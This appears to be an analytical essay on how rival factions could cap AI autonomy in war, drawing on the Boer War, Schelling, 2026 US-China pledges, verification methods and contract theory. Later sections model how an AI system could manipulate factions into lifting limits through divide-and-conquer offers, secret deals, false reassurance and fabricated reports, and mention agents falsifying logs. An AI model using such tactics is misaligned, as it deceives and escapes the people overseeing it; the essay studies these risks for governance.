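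Accounts of the siege disagree about the order of events, but Cronjé must have been protesting about Africans whom Baden-Powell had armed in its first weeks. The journalist Martin Plaut presents Cronjé's letter as a response to the best-known step, the arming of a 300-man African unit called the Black Watch, which he dates to April and May 1900. This order is impossible if the letter dates from October 1899. Cronjé had also left Mafeking by late November and surrendered to the British in February 1900.

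The Boers broke the understanding too. Mongalo reports that they armed Africans along the Crocodile River in November 1899 to protect their borders. Jan Smuts, a Boer leader, later admitted only one case. He claimed an incompetent officer had put armed Africans into forts outside Mafeking without his government's knowledge. British officers reported other cases. One of them did not believe Boer prisoners who told him the Africans with them only did work such as digging and driving oxen. Plaut says the evidence historians have gathered contradicts Smuts.

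### How the exceptions grew

The British government never openly abandoned the rule but allowed a series of exceptions, most of which met a real need. W. P. Schreiner, the prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony, at first opposed any African involvement in the fighting, but when the Boers threatened to invade, he let African forces in the Transkei defend their own districts. Sir Alfred Milner, Britain's senior official in South Africa, wanted arming to be a last resort but left the decision to local officials. By December 1899 magistrates were raising African forces along the Cape's borders.

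Lord Roberts, who commanded the British army for most of 1900, ordered that no Africans be armed for active service against the Boers, and threatened to punish African employees who wore uniform. Lord Kitchener, who replaced him late that year, was more flexible. The Boers had turned to guerrilla warfare, and Kitchener was building thousands of small forts, called blockhouses, to restrict their movements. He did not have enough soldiers to guard the blockhouses, and in the second half of 1901 the government and the army accepted that armed Africans could guard them.

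In a letter to a Boer general that August, printed in *Some Correspondence between the British and Boer Military Officials*, Kitchener said that he employed Africans as scouts and police, especially in low-lying country where white men caught fever. He added that the Boers had armed Africans as well.

Ministers in London kept narrowing their description of how the army used armed Africans. In *Military employment of natives*, from Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lord Stanley of the War Office says that arming Africans "for offensive purposes" would break all orders. By 24 January 1902, he was saying that they received arms "only for self-protection" (Hansard, 1902). Eleven days later William Brodrick, the War Secretary, denied that armed Africans scouted or held blockhouses. He conceded that armed African watchmen guarded the railways between the blockhouses, and said they needed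 weapons because Boers had shot some of them in cold blood (Hansard).

In April 1902, after repeated questions from London, Kitchener reported a total of 10,053 armed African and Coloured men ("Coloured" is the South African term for people of mixed ancestry). Mongalo's partial breakdown lists 2,496 Africans in the Cape and 4,696 elsewhere, so the remaining 2,861 were presumably Coloured. Plaut thinks 10,053 is far too low and mentions another 5,000 to 6,000 town guards in the Cape, most of them Coloured. Adding them gives 15,000 to 16,000, close to the lower end of the National Army Museum's estimate of 15,000 to 30,000.

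The upper figure is less certain. David Lloyd George, an opponent of the war, told Parliament in March 1902 that the British employed 30,000 armed Africans, but Mongalo finds it unclear how he reached that number. As many as 100,000 Africans worked for the British. The museum counts these workers separately from the armed men, but the estimate Mongalo takes from Warwick seems to include both.

Most histories omitted these figures for decades. Warwick's *Myth of a white man's war* (1983) quotes an Oxford history from 1971 that still described the agreement as intact. Officials had an interest in denying the breaches, and historians assumed that practice had matched the stated policy. A faction could make the same mistake if it judged its rival by the rival's public commitments.

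### Who broke the pact, and who paid for it

Baden-Powell's case suggests that a single commander under pressure may be the weak point of a tacit agreement. Britain had a far larger army than the Boers and expected to win, but its garrison at Mafeking was outnumbered and surrounded. A government that can win without breaking a cap still has to stop its most desperate officer from breaking it. Britain made the later exceptions while it was winning, because Kitchener was short of men.

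Most of these breaches met a military need and were not reprisals. Schelling draws the same distinction in the extracts on Isegoria, citing China's entry into the Korean War as a tactical move. The threat of retaliation does little to restrain a commander who expects to lose his position anyway.

The agreement did not collapse completely. Neither side tried to raise a mass African army from a population of four million, although each accused the other of breaking the rules. Their shared fear of African power probably kept the breaches limited. Similarly, if two factions both feared an AI system and one made it a small concession, the other might match that concession without granting the system full freedom. But the risk would be greater than it was with a small number of rifles, because one poorly chosen permission could let an AI system obtain others by itself.

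Africans who supported Britain had reason to expect something in return. Chamberlain had called their treatment in the Transvaal disgraceful, and Milner had said that civilisation, not race, was the test for political rights. When British troops reached Johannesburg in 1900, African workers burned the passes that the Boer government had made them carry. At Mafeking, Baden-Powell had cut Africans' rations during the siege, and he later played down their part in the defence. Manaka's *From spoiling natives to no work, no food* describes annual dinners after the war that celebrated the British as the town's defenders and left out the Barolong.

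The Treaty of Vereeniging, signed on 31 May 1902, disappointed these hopes more lastingly. It postponed any decision on votes for Africans in the former Boer republics until those territories had self-government. White voters would choose the new governments, so the delay amounted to a refusal. When the colonies joined to form the Union of South Africa in 1910, Africans in the former republics still could not vote. After competing for African help during the war, the two enemies had protected white rule together. An AI system that predicted similar treatment would seek its concessions before helping, in a form that neither side could later revoke.

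### Is human approval a clear limit?

Schelling wrote about armies, so applying his test to AI systems goes beyond his work. At first sight, the rule "no autonomous action without human approval" passes the test. Like "no gas", it requires no numbers, and both factions would probably think of it without talking to each other.

Both "action" and "approval" are matters of degree. Suppose an AI system runs an army's fuel supply. An officer could read every order before it goes out, approve a day's 500 orders together, sign a standing instruction once a month, or have 30 seconds to object before each order takes effect. A human in some sense approves the orders in every case, but the system has far more freedom in the last case than in the first, and no point between them is an obvious place to stop.

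The exceptions that weakened the South African pact have plausible counterparts.

| Exception in South Africa | Possible exception for an AI system |
|---|---|
| African forces could defend their own districts against invasion | The system may shoot down incoming missiles without approval |
| The man on the spot decided when arming was necessary | A general cut off from headquarters may suspend approval |
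| Africans scouted where white soldiers caught fever | The system may act alone where jamming cuts its link to human operators |
| Watchmen carried weapons to protect themselves | The system may fight off intruders on its own computers |

Each exception would help the faction that allowed it and make the next one easier to justify. A system allowed to shoot down missiles without human approval might soon be allowed to destroy the launcher too. Approval can also weaken so gradually, with no change to the rule, that neither faction could say when the rule stopped working. An officer who once studied each order for ten minutes may come to approve each one in ten seconds because the system has usually been right.

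Limits that follow a physical boundary would be closer to differences of kind than of degree. The factions could forbid any AI system to send an order directly to a weapon, or to run on a machine outside its faction's buildings. These rules still need definitions, but the meaning of "none" is clearer. They would also leave much unrestricted, since a system could plan a whole campaign and have tired officers sign the orders. A ban on direct orders would hurt a faction with many drones and few officers more than its rival. In Schelling's account, enemies who cannot negotiate may have to accept such a lopsided limit.

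Freezing permissions at their present level has a different weakness. Each faction would know its own limit, but not exactly what the other had allowed its AI system to do on the chosen date. Schelling includes a return to the previous state of affairs among the outcomes on which negotiators tend to settle, but a pre-war border is easier to settle on because both sides can find it on a map.

A ban on all use of AI systems would be the closest equivalent of "no gas", but the factions would find it as hard to give up their systems as the armies in South Africa would have found it to give up African labour. Neither army tried to, and the work each allowed Africans to do gave it the means to expand the exceptions.

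If the factions want a limit, one of them could propose it before the need becomes urgent. Schelling imagines two parachutists, one of whom has mentioned that he would head for the highest hill if they were ever separated. After a crash, the other will go there even if he thought the idea stupid, because he has no better way to guess where his companion will be. Similarly, a faction could announce that it will not let an AI system give direct orders to weapons, and its enemy would know of the proposal even if it refused to reply. An enemy that wanted no limit would do better to make a different proposal than to stay silent, because then neither proposal would be the obvious choice.

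## Pledges on AI autonomy, and whether a breach could be seen

Governments have begun to propose such limits publicly. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The agreement has no published text. It is probably the closest that two major rivals have come to a cap on AI autonomy, although the United States and China are at peace and neither was bargaining with an AI system.

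### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first joint limit between the United States and China covered only nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. They arranged no inspections and did not define control, so a president with five minutes to accept or reject a computer's advice to launch would arguably still be in control. The statement also required little change from either government, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch.

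In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither limits what a country may let an AI system do. The announcements differ mainly in vocabulary. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump prefers that term, and the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control.

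The dialogue began in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first session. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date of the next one. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

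Official statements about the warning channel do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Factions under a cap would need a similar channel, because an AI system might exceed its limits without anyone's permission. The faction responsible would want to explain before its rival found out and assumed the worst. But the channel would help only if that faction knew about the incident and admitted it.

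Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account contains nothing about military decisions. A longer account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), includes the same line and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The two leaders also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a commitment to talks on nuclear risks but no clause on AI.

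No written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public evidence for it is his interview with CNBC and Trump's remark the same day that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails".

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also worded the limit in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. If an army used an AI system to order fuel, the first wording would require an officer to take part in every order. The last would let a general launch an offensive himself and then leave an AI system to run it for a month. A week after the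 interview, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The two countries have kept competing. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips in the week of the summit. Bessent argued that the race was unrelated to the agreement. Military plans may further strain the agreement. On 30 September, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders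 under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must keep.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva and in Ukraine

Governments have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

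About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block such rules. Two factions negotiating a cap would have an easier task in this respect, since each needs only the other's consent. But a cap also has to cover AI systems that plan a campaign, spend the army's money or switch off their own monitors, which a rule on weapons would not.

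Russia and Ukraine took different positions in Geneva while fighting each other. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Russia obstructed stricter limits on autonomous weapons, and lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol. These positions are weak evidence of what either army does. Ukraine can favour a rule that would also bind Russia and still use every autonomous weapon it has until the rule takes effect. Both armies have used drones whose software keeps steering towards a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal, so both have a military reason to want more autonomy.

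There appears to be no public evidence that either army limits its weapons' autonomy because the other does. Even if they did, outsiders might not be able to tell, because a drone that a soldier guided all the way can leave the same crater as one that chose its own target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

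### What AI companies have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of its models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that makes such a pledge alone is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. A cap would reduce that disadvantage, because each side would hold back only as long as the other did.

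In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to accept embedded outside evaluators. He committed Anthropic to accepting them regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator inside a company could in principle see that an AI system had received new permissions, which is very hard to see from outside. How much evaluators learn will depend on their access to logs and staff, and the public will benefit only if they are allowed to publish their findings. A company can also sue an evaluator who sells its secrets, whereas a faction would have no such remedy against a neutral inspector who passed its plans to the enemy.

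### When a faction has broken the cap

Two factions need to agree on what a breach is before they can look for one. One workable definition is that a faction breaches the cap when it lets an AI system hold a power in practice that the cap forbids, whether or not the system has used it. For example, a system that has the password to an army's bank account can spend the money, even if the regulations forbid it and the system has never done so. If the factions counted only the use of a power, the first breach they noticed might decide the war.

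AI systems can also take powers that nobody gave them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If a faction's system did something similar, the factions could treat it as an accident if that faction took the power back and told its rival within, say, a day of finding out. The rival would still have trouble telling a real accident from a breach disguised as one.

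A cap could forbid an AI system to act without human approval. The rival can see some of the system's actions and sometimes the time between them. If guns return fire two seconds after radar detects a shell, no officer had time to consider the order. The rival can also roughly estimate how much time officers have to approve each order. Suppose it intercepts enough radio traffic to estimate that enemy headquarters sends 50,000 orders a day, and a prisoner reveals that ten officers approve them, each working eight hours a day. That leaves less than six seconds per order. The prisoner may be wrong, though, and most of the orders may be trivial.

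The faction could comply with this rule on paper by having officers approve orders in bulk, or by writing a script that approves them automatically. It could also define "action" too broadly. If a general approves the goal of keeping a division supplied, his staff can argue that the thousands of purchases and convoys that follow are parts of one approved action.

A ban on removing monitoring would give the rival much less to observe, because monitoring happens indoors and has no immediate effect on the battlefield. Spies might learn that a team of monitors had moved to other duties. But a faction can keep every monitor and still weaken the monitoring. Suppose human monitors read 5,000 of the 100,000 records that a system produces each week. If the system produces ten times as many records and the monitors still read 5,000, the share they read falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The faction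 could also raise the threshold at which software flags a record, or use a copy of the same AI system to monitor the original. To prevent this, the rule would have to fix the share of records that humans read, and the rival could check that share only from inside.

Access to money or computing power is easier to observe, because a purchase needs a seller. Banks can notice unusual payments, cloud companies know how much computing power their customers rent, and a large new data centre shows up in satellite images. Neutral countries could require their companies to report customers who might be acting for an AI system. The rule is weakest when a human makes the purchases. If a clerk buys whatever the system recommends, the system can direct spending without access to any account, and the bank has a record only of the clerk. The faction could also give the system more computing power without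 a purchase, by reassigning machines that had been doing other work.

### Why permissions are harder to check than chips

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by two properties that affect how well they suit arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and when the technology is widely used, close inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

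Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology. Countries failed to reach agreements on almost all of them. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it has few uses, so countries could tolerate intensive inspections. Warships and aircraft are widespread but easier to recognise, so agreements on them could rely on national intelligence or on inspections with limited access. Vaynman and Volpe used their own case studies to sort the technologies into these groups, and they set political causes aside. The pattern is therefore good evidence that technology affects whether countries reach agreements, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

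AI permissions probably belong deep in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical properties, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. A supervised AI system and an unsupervised one can be the same model, running on the same chips in the same building, and switching between them may take no longer than changing a setting. Integration is also high if the system handles supplies, intelligence and planning, because an inspector who examines its permissions may learn about all three. Under a cap, both the permitted and the forbidden uses are military, so a rival can't identify a breach just from knowing that an army is using the system.

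The factions might escape the dead zone by agreeing to a narrower limit, such as the ban on AI systems sending orders directly to weapons. Inspectors could then examine the weapons without entering headquarters, which would expose fewer secrets.

Most proposals for checking AI agreements concern computing power, which at least has a physical form. The table compares these proposals with methods that rely on people and spies. The permissions entries apply these methods to a cap on permissions, a use none of their designers had in mind.

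| Method | What it could show about computing power | What it could show about permissions | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips there are and whether any leave | Little, unless inspectors also see settings and logs | Usable now, if the host admits inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where the chips are | Nothing | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
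| Chip-based guarantees | How much computation a training run used | Whether orders carried an approval signature | Still needs development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the witness knows | Whatever the witness knows | Usable now |
| Intelligence | Large sites, purchases and electricity use | Occasional evidence from intercepts, agents and captured equipment | In use |

Scher and Thiergart explain how the checks on computing power would work. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none left. The time a chip took to answer servers in known places could show roughly where it was, though anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the answers. A data centre could keep a register of the work its chips did, and inspectors could check it by repeating part of that work on machines that both sides trusted. Engineers could restrict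 the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group could run a finished model but the groups could not efficiently train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research before use.

Counting chips would help enforce a ban on extra computing power, but it would reveal almost nothing about compliance with the other two rules. An AI system uses about the same amount of computing power to order fuel whether or not an officer approves the order. Inspectors would instead have to monitor inference, the everyday running of a finished model, wherever a copy of the model was in use. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult because the inspectors would first have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's files inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

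An army would find this hard to accept. It would want copies of the model in field headquarters and vehicles, where they could keep working if the enemy destroyed the data centre. It would also be reluctant to tell the enemy where the data centre was. Some location checks could reduce this risk by revealing only a chip's general area, but an area small enough to be useful to an inspector might also help the enemy bomb the data centre.

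Chip-based guarantees come closest to checking permissions. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a security processor in with each AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, read the data passing through and sign statements about it. For example, it could confirm that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. Under a cap, it might confirm that every order leaving the chip was signed by one of 40 named officers, without revealing anything about the orders themselves to the rival. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and its makers could also design it to disable the chip permanently.

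The signature would not prove that the officer had read the order, and the processor could not detect an order that came from an ordinary chip elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues describe checks on military systems such as drones as more speculative than their other uses. They write that it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap out the chip in a conflict.

They also suggest that a chip could stop working unless it installed an update every three months or so. This would keep the chip's security up to date, but two factions would have to decide who approves the updates. If both had to agree, either could cripple the other's AI systems by refusing during a battle. If each approved its own, a faction could approve an update that made its chips give false reports.

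Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, though early versions may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each faction would also need to examine the design and supply chain closely enough to trust devices in the enemy's hands. This would be much harder for two armies already at war than for two governments preparing for a possible war.

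Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of claim. People may notice changes in permissions that leave no physical trace. Monitors moved to other work know that monitoring has shrunk, and officers know when orders stop arriving for approval. But a single administrator may be able to change a permission without telling them, and anyone who reports it to the enemy in wartime risks execution for treason. The information may also come too late, as Vladimir Pasechnik's evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

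Armies at war capture each other's equipment, a source of evidence that peacetime inspectors usually lack. The software in a captured drone may show whether the drone could attack without an operator's approval, but it will not show whether commanders let other drones do so, or what the AI system at headquarters is allowed to do.

Scher and Thiergart also consider whether two countries could develop an AI inspector that both trusted, or design their AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think the second idea is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Either way, it is a poor basis for a cap, because factions that could rely on an AI system to refuse forbidden powers would have much less to fear from giving it some powers.

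### What an AI system's logs would give away

Full logs of an AI system's work would settle many disputes about a cap, because they could show each order, who approved it and how long the approval took, but they would also reveal the war plan. An enemy who read that the system had ordered bridging equipment and three days' fuel to a village beside a river would know where to expect an attack. Removing the contents of the orders would help only partly, because a jump from 500 approvals a day to 2,000 would still suggest that an offensive was coming. If most of the signatures belonged to one division's officers, the enemy could also guess where.

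A faction could withhold its logs until the plans in them were out of date. For example, it could send encrypted logs to a neutral country every day and release each day's key two months later. This would make a breach hard to deny, but a rival might lose the war before learning of it.

Checks that protect secrets could reduce this delay by giving only a yes or no answer, such as whether every order since the last check had carried a valid signature. They would have to come at random, because a faction that knew the timetable could break the cap just after one check and win before the next. Suppose the AI system's full help decides the war in 12 days, the checks are always accurate, and the rival can match a concession at once. If checks come once every 30 days on average, the chance that at least one falls within those 12 days is about 33 per cent. In the running example, this is just enough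 to deter an evenly matched faction, which requires a 29 per cent chance of detection. Deterring a losing faction requires 57 per cent, so the checks would have to come about once a fortnight on average.

A yes or no answer reveals far less than a log, but the rival also has to know that the check covers every machine that can send orders. Listing them all would reveal much about how a faction's headquarters worked. If the faction left some out to protect them, it could use those machines to break the cap, and checks on the listed machines would still find no breach.

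Both sides also depend on records that the AI system cannot alter. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, and a system with access to a faction's records could do the same. The faction might then repeatedly assure its rival, in good faith, that the system was within its limits when it was not.

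## How an AI could tempt one side to defect

An AI system seeking more freedom can try to persuade a faction to break the cap. It can choose which faction to approach, what to offer and who else hears about the offer. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one party (the principal) makes separate deals with several others (the agents), and each agent that accepts harms the rest.

### Why customers sign deals that hurt them all

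*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) considers a monopolist that asks its customers to promise not to buy from any competitor. Chicago school economists had argued that this could not be profitable. Customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains, so they would demand more for the promise than it was worth to the monopolist.

That argument fails if a competitor needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. Suppose there are 100 customers and a competitor needs 15. Once 86 have signed, the competitor stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign expects to pay the monopoly price either way, so the monopolist can get his signature for almost nothing. If he expected the others to refuse, he would refuse as well. Either outcome can last, though all 100 customers would be better off if everyone refused. *Naked Exclusion Reply* adds that the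 victims must expect the tactic to succeed and must be unable to coordinate against it.

If a monopolist with two customers needs both to sign, either can block the scheme, so each will demand its full loss and the Chicago argument holds again. If it needs only one, it can compensate that customer in full and charge both the monopoly price afterwards. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (2020) credits Segal and Whinston with showing that a divide-and-conquer strategy can be profitable even without a coordination failure among buyers, as long as the seller need not sign up every buyer. An AI system trying to break a cap meets that condition, because it needs only one of the two factions.

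### What the system could charge

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, fits many problems of this kind into one model, from takeover bids to the sale of a nuclear weapon. In the first version, the principal publicly commits to an offer for each agent, and the agents then accept or refuse at the same time. Agent i accepts if

uᵢ(x) − tᵢ ≥ uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ).

The left side is what the agent gets when everyone accepts (x lists all the deals), minus its payment t to the principal. The right side is what it would get by refusing alone. The principal raises each payment until the two sides are equal, so it earns more when refusing would leave the agent worse off. If every deal harms those who refuse, the principal tends to make more deals than the parties as a group would want.

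In the running example, each faction's chance of victory is 0.50 if both keep the cap and 0.35 if both concede. If only one concedes, its chance is 0.56 and its rival's is 0.14. Suppose the system could also demand something the factions value in return for its help, such as control of power stations after the war. If both accept, each has a 0.35 chance, but a faction that alone refused would have only 0.14, so each would give up the equivalent of as much as 0.21 to avoid that outcome. The system could then obtain 0.42 in total, leaving each faction with the equivalent of a 0.14 chance, compared with 0.50 if both had refused. If the system asked for more autonomy instead of power stations, the takeover risk would rise for both factions and the calculation would be more complicated.

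To collect that much, the system needs each faction to expect the other to accept, because a faction that expects its rival to refuse gains only 0.06 by accepting. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when the principal cannot steer the agents towards the expectations it prefers, or has to offer them all the same terms. Both restrictions reduce the amount of trade if agents are keener to accept when others do, as the factions are here.

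If the system could not control what each faction expected the other to do, it could demand 0.06 from A, which A would concede even if B refused, and then 0.21 from B. A would accept because it gains from the deal, and B would accept for fear of being the only one to refuse. The system would get 0.27 in total, down from 0.42 when it controls expectations. Economists call this divide and conquer. The principal offers one agent terms good enough to accept whatever the other does, and can then demand more from the other. If the system also had to offer both factions the same terms, it could demand only 0.06 from each, or 0.12 in total. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* works out the best order in which to approach the agents for a large class of such problems. The principal ranks the agents and starts with an offer that the first will accept whatever the others do.

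A public offer of this kind could break even a cap that both factions wanted to keep. At a takeover risk of 40 per cent, a lone defector gets 0.48, less than the 0.50 it has under the cap, so neither side wants to defect first. But if the system offers A slightly more help, enough to raise its chance of victory if there is no takeover from 80 to 84 per cent, defecting alone is worth 0.504 to A. If the factions have to answer at the same time, A accepts. B expects this and accepts too, and both end up with 0.30.

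### Secret offers

Segal also models offers that only the recipient sees. The principal can never do better with these private offers than with public commitments, because after making one deal it is free to make another that harms the first agent.

His example is a supplier selling an ingredient to two competing firms, whose product sells for 1 minus the total quantity. The three parties together earn most if the firms buy half a unit between them, say a quarter each. But once firm 1 has paid for its quarter, the supplier and firm 2 do best for themselves by trading three-eighths. The price of the product then drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and firm 1's revenue from 0.125 to about 0.094. Firm 1 can foresee this, so it will not pay the full price.

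A would have the same worry about the AI system. After A had conceded in return for exclusive help, the system could offer the same help to B, which would concede up to 0.21 for it. A would then have 0.35 instead of 0.56, less than if it had kept the cap. Although the system gains from secrecy until A accepts, it may then gain from telling B what A has done. A faction that understood this would count the system among those likely to expose its defection.

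A secret offer may also frighten its recipient less. Segal assumes that agents have passive beliefs, meaning that an agent who receives an unexpected offer still believes the others have received only what he already expected. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise in equilibrium when offers are public, but not when offers are private and beliefs are passive. In the running example, A would then learn nothing new about B from a secret approach. At a takeover risk of 40 per cent, A would still prefer to keep the cap if it had trusted B before. At 30 per cent, A would be tempted anyway, because it gains by defecting whatever B does.

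Passive beliefs seem unlikely in a war. A general who receives a secret offer may well conclude that his enemy has received one too, and then it frightens him as much as a public offer would.

*Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li 2025), a preliminary paper, describes another exception. It considers a principal that can make a deal with one agent but not with an outsider who will react to it. A principal that insists on terms that can lead to only one outcome can do better by dealing in private than in public. The theory therefore does not settle whether an AI system would want secrecy. In a war, secrecy also helps by making the rival less likely to notice the defection in time to match it.

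### How long two factions could hold out

Customers in *Naked Exclusion* may sign because they fail to coordinate. In *Contracts and Externalities* (2003 working paper, published 2006), Genicot and Ray rule out this failure and still find that the agents lose. In their model, an agent who has not signed is worse off the fewer others remain free. If the principal can approach each agent only once, it makes good offers to a first group all at once, then much worse offers to the rest one by one. If it can keep coming back, the agents may be able to delay, but they must give in within a finite time. Even counting the delay, they end up with less than if they had all stayed free.

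Two factions fit the main assumption, since A's chance of victory falls from 0.50 to 0.14 once B has conceded, but it is less clear that they would have to give in. The first agents to sign need good terms, and an AI system that can offer only military help cannot give them to both sides, because whatever helps one harms the other. If A expects B to match its concession in time, accepting leaves A with 0.35. The system would have to provide another 0.15 of value by other means to make accepting as good as the cap. Two factions that can see and answer each other's moves could therefore keep refusing as long as a takeover remains likely enough to worry them.

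More troubling, the result lets the principal repeat its offer, so the cap holds only if both factions refuse every time. A faction that refused during a stalemate may get the same offer the day after losing a city.

### Shifting the threshold

In the running example, an evenly matched faction will keep to the cap if its rival has at least a 29 per cent chance of detecting and matching a defection. An AI system could lower the chance of detection or raise the threshold needed for deterrence.

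Suppose B would normally detect a defection 40 per cent of the time. Defecting is then worth 0.476 to A, less than the 0.50 A has under the cap. If secrecy lowers the chance of detection to 25 per cent, defecting is worth about 0.51, so A has a reason to defect.

The system can raise the chance needed by persuading a faction that it is safer than the faction thought, or by promising more help. The table shows the effect of each on an evenly matched faction and on the losing faction, which has a 30 per cent chance of victory under the cap.

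| What the faction believes | Detection needed, evenly matched | Detection needed, losing |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk 30%, original promise of help | 29% | 57% |
| Takeover risk 20%, original promise | 58% | 75% |
| Takeover risk 30%, chance of victory 10 points higher than first promised | 46% | 68% |
| Both changes | 69% | 81% |

The larger promise to the evenly matched faction is a 90 per cent chance of victory, instead of 80, if there is no takeover. After either kind of persuasion, a 40 per cent chance of detection is too low to deter that faction from breaking the cap. The losing faction starts so close to defecting that it needs much less persuasion.

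Persuasion changes what a faction believes about the takeover risk without changing the risk. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, a faction that believes the risk is 20 per cent expects a payoff of 0.544 from defecting. If the risk is really 30 per cent, the expected payoff is 0.476, and defecting harms the faction as well as its enemy.

When the risk is 40 per cent and both sides would rather hold, the system can try to spread suspicion instead. Without monitoring, a faction should defect if it thinks its rival is just over 10 per cent likely to do so. A fabricated report of a rival's offer might be enough, and so might a truthful statement that the system is talking to both sides. If monitoring gives each side a 50 per cent chance of detecting a defection, that threshold rises from 10 per cent to 55.

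It is uncertain whether an AI system could persuade a government not to fear a takeover. A war cabinet has advisers who disagree, its own test results and an obvious reason to distrust what a system says about its safety. But a cabinet that is losing the war may be eager to believe that the system is safe.

### Approaching part of a faction

The system does not have to persuade a whole government. A general whose division is about to surrender might give it control of his artillery, and a minister who expects to lose his post might want its help against his colleagues. Each would get much of the benefit, while most of the takeover risk would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

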